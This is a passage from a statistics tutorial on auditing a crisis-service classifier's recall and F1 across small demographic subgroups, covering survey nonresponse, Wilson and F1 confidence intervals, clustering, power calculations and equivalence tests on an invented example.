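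This check can miss a difference between respondents and non-respondents in a small subgroup. If asexual users' d is 15%, their non-respondents account for 34 of the 8,500 positives in the bottom row, so the 74.1% would move by less than half a point whether the classifier missed all 34 or caught them all. The check can also raise a false alarm. If a subgroup with low recall rarely answers, non-respondents as a whole will have lower recall than respondents, even if the respondents within each subgroup are perfectly representative.

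A service can also compare the messages of users who answer with those of users who do not. Gallo and colleagues compared message length, the delay between messages, emotional vocabulary and verb tenses at Crisis Text Line. They report differences, but in their one published example, the sentence contradicts the figures on which group used more positive-emotion words.

A difference in conversation length between users who answer and those who do not biases the recall estimate only if the classifier does better at some lengths than at others, which the service can test on all its conversations. Comparing the two groups will not reveal differences in anything the service did not record, such as whether the user was alone or trusted the survey.

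**Reweighting.** If respondents and non-respondents differ in recorded ways, the auditor can give more weight to the respondents who resemble people who rarely answer. The auditor estimates each user's probability of answering from the recorded data and counts each respondent as one divided by that probability. Suppose bisexual respondents sent 100 urgent conversations:

| Conversation | Positives | Flagged | Chance of answering | Weight |
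|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 | 72 | 20% | 5 |
| Short | 20 | 8 | 5% | 20 |

Unweighted recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. After weighting, the long conversations count as 400 positives, of which 360 are flagged, and the short ones count as 400 positives, of which 160 are flagged, so recall falls to 520 out of 800, or 65%.

The correction is right only if bisexual users who answered after a short conversation are like those who had a short conversation and did not answer. It also usually relies on chances of answering estimated from all users together, which will be wrong for bisexual users if conversation length has a different effect on their willingness to answer. The weighted result depends heavily on 20 conversations, and changing whether the classifier flagged one of them would move recall by 2.5 points. Weighting also cannot correct for the absence of people who had no chance of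 answering, such as users in acute crisis if they all leave before the survey.

Some people contact a service several times and answer the survey once. If the service can link their conversations, it also knows their subgroup in the conversations after which they ignored the survey. The auditor can then compare recall within a subgroup between conversations with and without a survey answer, which the other checks cannot do. This check doesn't cover people who never answer, and linking conversations reduces anonymity.

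A service could also send a random sample of non-respondents a single question a few days later. Some will still not reply, but the service will no longer have to rely on assumptions about those who do.

A different kind of test is to rerun an audit without the records that have unknown demographics. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports an audit of software that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment in advance. The main analysis adjusted the gaps for other demographic variables and kept "Unknown" as a category of each. When the evaluators dropped the records with unknown values, the results for sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed consistent, while those for race and ethnicity became more variable. This shows that the adjustment didn't depend much on how the evaluators handled unknowns. But neither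 version counts people whose ethnicity is unknown in any ethnic group's error rate, so the rerun cannot show whether they fare worse.

Auditors should also be careful with a reassuring result from *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025). Using American census survey data, Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels and recorded whether an audit then recommended a different method for reducing unfairness. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than the 53.8% when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a new random seed, which also changed the sampled records. However, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods under test and used the full set to measure the gaps, which an auditor working from a survey cannot do.

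### Narrowing the range with stated assumptions

None of these checks proves that respondents are representative, but they can support an assumption that is weaker than that and still useful. A convenient one concerns r, the chance of answering among users whose urgent messages the classifier flagged, divided by the chance among those it missed. If recall is expressed as odds (flagged positives divided by missed ones), the correction is simple:

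true odds = respondents' odds / r

The formula does not include the unknown d. Heterosexual respondents' odds are 720/180 = 4. With answering rates of 16% and 12%, r is 4/3 and the true odds are 4/(4/3) = 3, or a recall of 75%.

For all users together, the service can calculate r from its own records. In the invented service it is also 4/3, because 1,200 of the 7,500 flagged users answered (16%) and 300 of the 2,500 missed ones did (12%). For a single subgroup, r is an assumption. The table shows what different assumptions imply:

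| Assumption | Heterosexual users | Asexual users |
|---|---|---|
| d is 15% in each group | 12.0–97.0% | 10.0–95.0% |
| d is 15%, and the total of missed non-respondents is 2,200 | 60.3–97.0% | 10.0–95.0% |
| d is 15%, and non-respondents' recall is within 10 points of respondents' | 71.5–88.5% | 58.2–75.2% |
| r is between 1 and 2 | 66.7–80.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| r is 4/3, as for all users | 75.0% | 60.0% |
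| r is 1, so respondents are representative | 80.0% | 66.7% |

The service already knows the total in the second row. Heterosexual non-respondents sent 5,100 urgent messages, and the classifier missed only 2,200 urgent messages from all non-respondents, so it must have caught at least 2,900 of the 5,100. This raises the lower bound for heterosexual users from 12% to 60%. The lower bound for asexual users doesn't change, because their 34 messages could all be among the 2,200 missed.

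If r is between 1 and 2, the gap is between zero and 30 points, so asexual users do no better than heterosexual users anywhere in that range. But the auditor has to defend these limits. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* judges the plausibility of such limits by informally comparing them with the influence of observed factors. Here, the auditor could calculate r separately for long and short conversations, day and night, and each topic. If r never exceeds 1.6, an upper limit of 2 looks cautious. The lower limit of 1 may be harder to justify. A flag can lead to an ambulance being called, and a person being taken to hospital will not fill in a survey. If that happens often, users whose messages the classifier caught answer less often than those whose messages it missed, and r is below 1.

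The auditor can also calculate how much r would have to differ between the groups for their true recall to be equal, so that readers can judge whether such a difference is plausible. Asexual respondents' odds are 4/2 = 2, half those of heterosexual respondents, so r would have to be twice as high for heterosexual users as for asexual users.

None of these ranges account for sampling error, because they treat the respondents' recall as exact. For asexual users, the recall estimate is based on six conversations. If the classifier had flagged one more of them, the figure for r = 4/3 would have risen from 60.0% to 78.9%.

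## Precision, recall and F1 for one small group

Recall among respondents can differ from a subgroup's true recall because of chance as well as selective disclosure. Even if the asexual users who answered the invented service's survey were representative, the audit would rest on the 60 conversations they happened to have, and a different 60 could have given a different score. A confidence interval puts a range around the score to allow for this. The usual choice is a 95% interval, which is calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

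In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) informally searched a psychology database for articles that used large language models and reported precision and recall or F1. Fewer than half of these articles gave any measure of uncertainty.

### Which conversations count

The width of the interval depends on how many conversations the score is calculated from. Recall is calculated only from the positive conversations, of which there are far fewer than 60. Precision is calculated only from the flagged ones, and F1 from those that are positive, flagged or both.

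| Score | Relevant sample | Heterosexual users | Asexual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP + FN | 900 | 6 |
| Precision | TP + FP | 1,200 | 7 |
| F1 | TP + FP + FN | 1,380 | 9 |
| Accuracy | All conversations | 9,000 | 60 |

(TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives.)

The 51 true negatives among asexual users affect only accuracy. If these users sent another thousand routine messages and the classifier flagged none of them, recall, precision and F1 would stay the same and would be no more certain. An audit that reports "n = 60" next to a recall of 66.7% therefore overstates the sample behind that figure tenfold.

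Anglin calculated how many relevant texts, or positives, an evaluation needs. If true recall is 80%, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires about 61 positives, and plus or minus 5 points requires about 245. The invented service finds six positives from asexual respondents in every 100,000 test conversations, so it would need about one million conversations for the wider interval and four million for the narrower one.

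### The Wilson interval

For a simple share such as recall or precision, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. If k of the n relevant texts are successes, then:

centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84. The classifier flagged four of the six positives from asexual users, so k = 4 and n = 6:

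centre = (4 + 1.92) / (6 + 3.84) = 0.602

half-width = 1.96 × √(1.33 + 0.96) / 9.84 = 0.302

The interval runs from 30.0% to 90.3%.

The formula comes from testing every possible true recall against the data. The interval includes each value that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 66.7%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation if that value were the true recall. For a true recall of 30% and six positives, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 6), or 18.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 36.7 points, and 30 + 36.7 = 66.7, so a true recall of 30% is only just compatible with the observed recall.

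The same calculation gives the other intervals for recall and precision:

| | Heterosexual users | Asexual users |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% (77.3–82.5%) | 66.7% (30.0–90.3%) |
| Precision | 60.0% (57.2–62.7%) | 57.1% (25.0–84.2%) |

One more caught conversation would have reversed the gap by raising recall for asexual users to 83.3%, but the new interval, 43.6% to 97.0%, would have overlapped most of the old one. If the classifier had caught one fewer, the interval would have been 18.8% to 81.2%, which still contains the heterosexual users' 80%. The classifier would have to miss four of the six before 80% fell outside the interval. (Checking whether one group's score lies inside another group's interval is only a rough guide, and a proper comparison needs a test of the difference.)

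These intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the respondents are a random sample of their subgroup and that the reference labels are correct, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Why two common intervals are too narrow

Textbooks usually start with the Wald interval:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

The 95% Wald interval uses the observed share to calculate the standard error, which makes it unreliable when the share is high and n is small. If the classifier catches four out of six conversations, the upper limit is 104%. If it catches all six, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though six conversations are too few to show that the classifier never misses.

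The percentile bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing six conversations at random from the original six, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates recall for each of a few thousand resamples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the original six contain no misses, no resample can contain one, so the interval again shrinks to the single value 100%.

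The table compares these intervals with some better ones:

| Method | 4 of 6 caught | 6 of 6 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 28.9–104.4% | 100–100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 33.3–100% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 30.0–90.3% | 61.0–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 22.3–95.7% | 54.1–100% |
| Bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 25.0–87.5% | 62.5–100% |

Anglin used simulations to measure how often each method's interval contains the true share. This rate, called coverage, should be 95%. The simulations fixed a true share between 50% and 95% and drew many samples of 10 to 250 texts. With fewer than 50 texts and a high true share, Wald coverage was often below 90% and sometimes below 60%. Even at true shares of 50% to 70%, it was often around 92.5%.

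Coverage was worst for classifiers with high recall. At a true recall of 95% and with 20 positives, the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap each covered the true value 66% of the time. With 10 positives, coverage fell to 40.1% for Wald and 38.1% for the bootstrap. A classifier with 95% recall catches all ten positives in about 60% of samples (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599), and in those samples both intervals shrink to the single point 100%, which excludes the true recall.

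When the percentile bootstrap intervals missed the true value, they mostly lay above it. In an audit, such an interval would make a classifier look more reliable for a small group than it is.

Anglin's remedy is to add invented observations, called pseudo-counts, before resampling. For recall, the auditor adds one success and one failure. Six out of six becomes seven out of eight, so some resamples contain misses, and the interval becomes 62.5% to 100%. Adding one of each kept coverage at or above 95% throughout Anglin's simulations for simple proportions. Adding two of each sometimes reduced coverage to 25% when there were fewer than 50 texts and the true proportion was 90% or 95%, presumably because the extra failures pulled the interval below the true value.

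The Wilson interval is similarly centred on the share that the auditor would get after adding about two successes and two failures, which matters less as the real data grow. The Agresti–Coull interval, which Anglin recommends as the default, adds two of each and then applies the Wald formula. Its coverage never fell below 92.5%, while Wilson's fell as low as 89%, at 11 texts and a true share of 95%.

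The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is a sensible choice for describing a group's recall. An auditor who wants to certify that recall meets a minimum should consider Clopper–Pearson, because overstating the lower limit would be the worse mistake.

Other simulations mostly give similar results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely on small tests of language models. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible true value as equally likely. For four out of six, the Bayesian interval is 29.0% to 90.1%, almost the same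 as the Wilson interval.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, rate the percentile bootstrap more highly, calling it the most robust method across settings. In their tests on the accuracy of medical image classifiers, Wilson's advantage mattered only below about 25 images. At 10 images, Wilson coverage was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap. All three studies favour Wilson for a subgroup with six positives, so the disagreement matters little there. It also partly reflects the choice of score, since the most striking failures in Anglin's tests occurred at true shares of 90% or more. André and colleagues trace most of the bootstrap's failures in classification to datasets in which some classes are rare, as positives are at a crisis service.

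The percentile bootstrap is still in use. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, a study of software that selects articles for literature reviews, used it with 1,000 resamples for every score except F1. An auditor using a software package should therefore check which method the package uses.

### An interval for F1

F1 needs a different approach because it is not a simple share. In the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), each true positive counts twice. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, solve this with a related score called F*:

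F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, introduced the name F* for a quantity also known as the Jaccard coefficient. It is the share of relevant texts that the classifier got right, where the relevant texts are those that are positive, flagged or both. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by TP + FP + FN gives:

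F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*)

F1 rises whenever F* rises, so the auditor can calculate a Wilson interval for F* and convert its endpoints to F1. The converted interval contains the true F1 exactly when the original interval contains the true F*.

For asexual users, the calculation has three steps:

1. F* is 4 / (4 + 3 + 2) = 4/9, or 0.444.
2. The Wilson interval for four out of nine is 0.189 to 0.733.
3. The lower end converts to 2 × 0.189 / 1.189 = 0.318, and the upper end to 2 × 0.733 / 1.733 = 0.846.

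F1 is 61.5% for asexual users (interval 31.8% to 84.6%) and 68.6% for heterosexual users (interval 66.3% to 70.8%). If the classifier had caught one more urgent conversation from an asexual user, F1 for asexual users would have been 71.4%, so this gap would have reversed too.

Lam and colleagues give a real example in which a language model was used to find suggestions in posts on a software forum. Of the 833 posts in the test set, only 131 were suggestions, were flagged as suggestions by the model, or both. The model's F1 was 74.0%, with an interval of 66.9% to 80.1%.

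The method was tested on a million simulated samples for each of 18 combinations of sample size, base rate, precision and recall. With 25 texts, its intervals covered the true value 95.0% to 95.4% of the time. Wald intervals for F1 did so 90.3% to 92.9% of the time, and in one setting 23% of them extended beyond the possible range. Clopper–Pearson limits, converted in the same way, had about 97% coverage. However, the simulated base rates were 50% and 80%, so even in the least favourable setting a sample of 25 texts had an average of 15 relevant ones, compared with nine for the asexual users.

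Anglin's F1 simulations used a base rate of 10%, which is closer to that of a crisis service. With 30 to 100 texts, a range that includes the asexual users' 60 conversations, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one observation to each of the four counts raised coverage to about 95% in almost every simulated condition. For asexual users, the counts would become 5 true positives, 3 false negatives, 4 false positives and 52 true negatives, and the bootstrap would resample from these 64 observations. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian interval for F1 also adds one to each count and had good coverage in their tests.

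These methods let the number of positives vary from sample to sample. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* treats that number as fixed and models the true positives and false positives separately. This suits an audit where someone selected, say, 50 positive and 200 negative texts from each group. The Wilson conversion is easier to check by hand and suits a test set of conversations taken as they came in.

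### When one person wrote several of the texts

All the intervals so far assume that the texts are independent, but some people write to a crisis service many times. If the classifier does poorly on one person's way of writing, it will probably miss several of that person's messages, so six positives from two people give the auditor less information than six positives from six people.

The intra-class correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly texts by the same person resemble each other in whether the classifier gets them right. It is 0 if knowing the author does not help to predict an error, and 1 if the classifier always catches some people's messages and always misses other people's. If each person wrote B of the relevant texts, the auditor can convert their number n into an effective sample size:

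effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

The auditor then uses the effective sample size in the Wilson formula, with the observed share unchanged. Suppose 300 people wrote the 900 positives from heterosexual users, three each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is then 900 / 1.2 = 750.

Anglin also corrects for small numbers of people, because it is hard to estimate how much people differ from only a few of them. The correction multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom for n people. With 300 people it changes almost nothing, and the heterosexual users' interval becomes 77.0% to 82.7%.

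The correction is severe for small groups. Suppose three asexual users wrote the six positives, two each, with ρ again at 0.1. Before the correction, the effective sample size is 5.5 and the interval is 28.7% to 90.9%, close to the earlier interval. But t is 4.30 for three people, so the correction reduces the effective sample size to 1.1 and the interval becomes 10.4% to 97.2%.

Anglin's simulations did not go below five people, so the result for three is an extrapolation. They also used an estimate of ρ from the sample itself. If the invented service can link each user's conversations, it could estimate ρ more reliably from the positives of all its users. The extra correction may then be too harsh, though ρ for asexual users could differ from the overall figure.

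Anglin simulated 2,000 people with an average true recall of 90% and ρ of about 0.1, then drew samples of 5 to 50 people. When each person contributed about 30 texts, an Agresti–Coull interval that ignored which person wrote each text contained the true recall only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and also correcting for the small number of people raised it to 94.7%.

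An auditor can also adjust the bootstrap, which is useful for F1:

- **Cluster bootstrap.** The computer draws people at random with replacement and keeps all the texts of everyone it draws.
- **Hierarchical bootstrap.** The computer draws people in the same way, then also redraws texts within each person.

In both versions, Anglin adds one invented person with one text of each kind. With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap was accurate and gave narrower intervals than the hierarchical version. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, its coverage was 91.7%, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical version. Most crisis services probably resemble the case with few texts per person, although a small number of people write very often.

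The average number of texts per person can hide those frequent users. Suppose one person wrote 24 of the 54 positives from pansexual users and 30 other people wrote one each. The average is 1.7 texts per person, which gives an effective sample size of about 50 at ρ = 0.1. If we average over texts instead of people, the average text comes from someone who wrote about 11 texts. Setting B to 11 gives an effective sample size of about 27, which is more accurate when people contribute very different numbers of texts. A simple check is to recalculate recall with one randomly chosen positive from each person.

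The same problem arises in tests of language models when several questions concern one passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. The adjusted standard error was about three times as large on one reading test but only 10% larger on another. Miller's adjustment relies on a normal approximation that needs many groups of questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small samples its confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely, while a Bayesian model that included the groups did well.

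An auditor collecting more data learns more from new people than from more texts by the same people. In Anglin's example of 400 positives, with recall of 90% and ρ of 0.1, the interval is plus or minus 4.3 points at 10 texts per person and plus or minus 9.3 points at 50.

### Classifiers that assign several labels

A multi-label classifier can give one conversation several labels, such as "self-harm" and "eating disorder". Each label has its own four counts, so the auditor can calculate recall, precision and F1 for each as before. The difficulty begins when someone combines the labels into one score. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) distinguishes three ways of doing this:

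- Micro F1 adds up the counts for all labels and calculates one F1 from the totals.
- Macro F1 calculates F1 for each label and averages the results, so that every label has equal weight.
- Per-instance F1 compares the predicted and true labels of each text and averages over texts.

Suppose the invented service also labels conversations by topic, with these results for the 60 conversations from asexual users:

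| Label | Positives | Caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 20 | 18 | 4 | 85.7% |
| Self-harm | 6 | 4 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Eating disorders | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Micro F1 is 80.0% and macro F1 is 50.8%. If the classifier had caught the single conversation about an eating disorder, micro F1 would have been 82.1% and macro F1 84.1%. One conversation out of 60 therefore moves macro F1 by 33 points. Micro F1 is steadier because it mostly reflects the common label, so it can stay high even when the classifier fails completely on a rare one.

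If every text has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy and shares its weaknesses. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 texts in which micro F1 is 80% although recall for one of the three classes is only 50%.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". The first averages the F1 scores of the labels. The second averages precision and recall across labels, then calculates F1 from the two averages. In one of their examples, the first formula gives 2.0% and the second 50.5%, because one class has perfect precision and very low recall while the other has the reverse. They recommend the first formula, but an auditor should always state which one they used.

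Rare labels also cause problems in the bootstrap. About 36% of resamples of the 60 conversations would omit the only one about an eating disorder, making F1 for that label undefined. *CHD-Bench* (2026), a test of models that diagnose heart defects, drops a class from a resample's average if the class has no positives. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of clinical forecasting, gives an absent class an F1 of zero. In the invented example, dropping the label would raise macro F1 from about 51% to about 76% in those resamples and stretch the interval upwards. Counting it as zero would make the average look consistently low.

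The same choice can create a gap between groups. If one subgroup has no conversations about eating disorders and the auditor drops that label for that subgroup only, its average covers two labels while the other subgroups' averages cover three. The auditor should choose in advance labels that each have enough positives in every subgroup, and average over the same labels for every subgroup.

Per-instance F1 has a similar problem with conversations that have no labels. Suppose 35 of the group's 60 conversations have none and the classifier correctly assigns none to them. The group's average F1 is then at least 58% if each of the 35 counts as a perfect match, but at most 42% if each counts as zero.

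Intervals for combined scores need more data and more care. André and colleagues found that recall averaged equally over classes needed about 150 images to reach 94% coverage, compared with about 50 for accuracy. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) provides formulas based on the delta method, which approximates a curved relationship with a straight line. Like the Wald interval, these formulas suit large samples. A bootstrap is more flexible for a small group, but it should draw each conversation with all its labels, or all of a person's conversations together if some people wrote several times. Drawing labels separately would treat three labels on one conversation as three independent pieces of evidence.

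Some labels will have too few positives for a useful interval. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) reports an interval for macro F1 but none for the individual classes, because some classes have only two genes. An audit can likewise omit intervals for its rarest labels and print the raw counts. "0 of 1 caught" is harder to misread than a recall of 0%, which has a Wilson interval of 0% to 79% when there is only one positive.

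## Comparing groups and knowing what gap could be detected

The Wilson interval gives a range for one group's recall. Comparing two groups requires a range for the difference between their recalls, which is wider because chance affects both. An auditor can estimate its width before seeing any results, using only the number of positives in each group and a guess at the classifier's recall. For many subgroups, the estimated range is too wide for the comparison to be conclusive.

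### How many positives a comparison needs

The auditor first chooses two rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a gap when the true recalls are equal. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap of a stated size if it exists. If the groups have recalls r₁ and r₂, and m₁ and m₂ positives, the standard error of the gap is:

√(r₁(1 − r₁)/m₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/m₂)

At the 5% level, the auditor reports a gap when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed difference would cross the line only half the time. Raising this to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, so the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the positives in the smaller group gives:

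m₂ = r₂(1 − r₂) / ((gap/2.8)² − r₁(1 − r₁)/m₁)

Suppose the invented service wants to be able to detect a recall of 70% in a subgroup, compared with 80% for heterosexual users, who have 900 positives:

1. (0.10/2.8)² = 0.001276
2. 0.8 × 0.2/900 = 0.000178
3. 0.7 × 0.3/(0.001276 − 0.000178) = 191 positives

At a 10% base rate, getting 191 positives requires about 1,910 conversations from users who disclosed that they belong to the subgroup. At a 15% disclosure rate, the subgroup's members would need to have about 12,700 conversations in total. For asexual users, with six positives per 100,000 conversations, the service would need a test set of about 3.2 million conversations.

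Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,330 positives, seven times as many as detecting a ten-point gap. Much of that increase comes from uncertainty in the classifier's recall for heterosexual users. With 900 positives in the reference group, the service cannot reliably detect a gap below 3.7 points, however large the other group is.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general version of this formula that covers several scores and lets the auditor set a tolerated gap. If the service tolerates two points, a true gap of ten exceeds the tolerance by only eight, and the number of positives needed rises from 191 to 329. In their example, a model that predicts people's incomes, comparing recall took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing the share of each group that the model marked positive. (Their table's entry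 for precision repeats the terms for recall, apparently a misprint. The variance is precision × (1 − precision), divided by the share of texts flagged.)

They also work out that when a service must label both groups from scratch, the most efficient split is in proportion to the standard deviation of the score in each group. For recalls of 80% and 70%, that means 269 positives in the reference group and 309 in the other. If the reference group is large and already labelled, the service needs more than a third fewer positives from the small group.

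These figures hold only if each positive comes from a different person. If some people wrote several, the auditor will need more conversations to reach an effective sample size of 191.

### The minimum detectable gap

If the data already exist, the auditor can run the calculation in reverse and find the smallest gap that the available positives would reveal with 80% power. For the invented service's smaller groups, compared with heterosexual users, it gives:

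| Subgroup | Positives | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asexual | 6 | 52 points |
| Queer | 30 | 26 points |
| Pansexual | 54 | 19 points |
| Bisexual | 100 | 14 points |

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for six positives, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same answer, 53 points. The classifier's true recall for asexual users would have to be as low as about 27% for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

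An audit can still find smaller gaps than these, but it is less likely to, and it tends to exaggerate the gaps it finds. Suppose the true recall for queer users is 70%, which is a gap of ten points. The auditor will report a shortfall only if the classifier catches 19 or fewer of their 30 positives, which happens about 27% of the time. Catching 19 of 30 is a recall of 63%, so any shortfall the auditor reports will be 17 points or more.

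Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, report a minimum detectable gap beside each result. They tested an audit procedure on artificial patients, covering 16 diseases and 15 ways of grouping the patients, such as by age, income or race. They measured the gap in recall and the gap in the rate of false alarms among people without the disease, and used the larger of the two. Between age groups, this gap averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positives, so the minimum detectable gap was 33 points. The paper concludes that there may have been no disparity, or the audit may have been unable to detect it.

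These minimum detectable gaps are only a rough guide. For 12 of the 15 divisions, the average gap was below the minimum, yet seven of those 12 had significant gaps for all 16 diseases. This is probably because the minimum counts only positives, while the gap in false alarms draws on many more patients. A separate table of recommended group sizes contradicts itself. For 1,000 patients per group, it gives a 15% chance of detecting a five-point gap. But it also gives a minimum detectable gap of 4.6 points, which would put that chance above 80%. An auditor should calculate the minimum from the actual number of positives rather than copy a group size from this table.

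Power also depends on the test. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests on simulated data. A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. A fluctuation test checks whether a model's errors shift systematically between groups. At moderate gaps, the permutation test had almost no power, while the fluctuation test detected some of them. The fluctuation test kept high power even when the smaller group made up only 100 of 500 people. The auditor should therefore calculate power for the test the audit will use.

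### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe turns two Wilson intervals into an interval for the gap. If d is the reference group's recall minus the subgroup's, the limits are:

lower = d − √((r₁ − lower₁)² + (upper₂ − r₂)²)

upper = d + √((upper₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − lower₂)²)

For heterosexual and asexual users, d is 13.3 points, with a 95% interval from −10.5 to 50.1. The interval contains zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also contains a gap of 50 points, which would mean that the classifier misses about seven in ten urgent messages from asexual users. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that a large gap had been ruled out.

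Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that there is one but the sample is too small or too variable to reveal it. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, note that counting non-significance as success creates a perverse incentive, because researchers can almost always achieve it by making the sample small enough. A service could likewise get a clean audit by asking few users for their demographics.

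The misreading is common even among scientists. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims about non-significant results in article abstracts. In 63% of the claims, the researchers wrote that there was no effect. Some fairness audit methods have the same problem. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a procedure that certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for its gaps contain zero. By that rule, the invented service's classifier would pass for asexual users because, with only six positives, the interval is wide enough to contain zero.

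### Testing for equivalence

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. An auditor can, however, choose an equivalence margin, the largest gap they will treat as unimportant, and then show that the actual gap falls within it.

The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. With a margin of ten points, it works as follows:

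1. Assume that the subgroup's recall is at least ten points below the reference group's, and test whether the data rule this out at the 5% level.
2. Assume that it is at least ten points above, and test that in the same way.
3. If the data rule out both, conclude that the gap is smaller than ten points in either direction.

As a shortcut, the groups pass if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) states this rule for its own comparison of two methods. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The overall risk of wrongly passing the groups stays at 5%, since the true gap cannot be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

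An ordinary test passes the classifier unless the data show a gap, so a shortage of data makes it easier to pass. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the data to rule out a large gap, which is harder with less data. Singh and colleagues consider the ordinary test suitable for outside auditors, who want to demonstrate unfairness, and suggest that internal auditors may prefer to swap the hypotheses so that they can conclude that a model is fair. A service that wants to tell its users that the classifier works equally well for them needs an equivalence test.

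The margin must come from outside the data, because an auditor who has seen the interval can always choose a margin that contains it. In back pain research, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that researchers treat nine millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale as the smallest important difference, because patients begin to say they feel slightly better at that point. For a crisis service, a margin of ten percentage points means accepting up to ten extra missed messages for every 100 urgent messages from the subgroup, which many people would consider too many. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at the disparity that existed before the model. If counsellors reading messages in order of arrival already responded less reliably to one group, that gap could serve as an upper limit for the margin.

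*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a five-point margin to compare eight language models with similar scores, because those models differed from another group by at least 30 points. It also reported results for margins of three and seven points so that readers could see whether the conclusion depended on the choice. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For the invented service, that margin would be 7.6 points for bisexual users and 45.4 points for asexual users. This prevents the auditor from picking a convenient margin, but someone still has to decide whether 7.6 points is acceptable.

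Equivalence tests also need planning. If recall is 80% in both groups, an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within ten points requires about 162 positives in the smaller group. A five-point margin requires about 1,400. These figures assume that the true gap is zero, which is the easiest case. With 162 positives, the chance of success falls to about 60% if the true gap is three points and to under 40% if it is five, even though both gaps are well inside the ten-point margin.

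*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) reports a comparison of two training methods, with two runs of each, that failed to show equivalence within 0.01. Simulations showed that a design of that size would succeed only a few per cent of the time even if the methods were identical, so the failure was weak evidence about the methods. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, twelve runs of each method would have had a 36% chance of showing equivalence, and about 42 would have been needed for an 80% chance.

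### Three verdicts

With both kinds of test, each comparison has one of three results. The auditor has shown a gap if the 95% interval excludes zero, and has shown that the gap is within the margin if the 90% interval lies inside that margin. If neither is true, the comparison is unresolved.

The next table applies these rules, with a ten-point margin, to the invented service. It adds two subgroups, gay or lesbian respondents and respondents who answered "unsure". A positive gap means that recall is lower for the subgroup than for heterosexual users.

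| Subgroup | Flagged/positives | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 68/100 | 12.0 | 3.2 to 22.0 | 4.5 to 20.3 | Gap shown |
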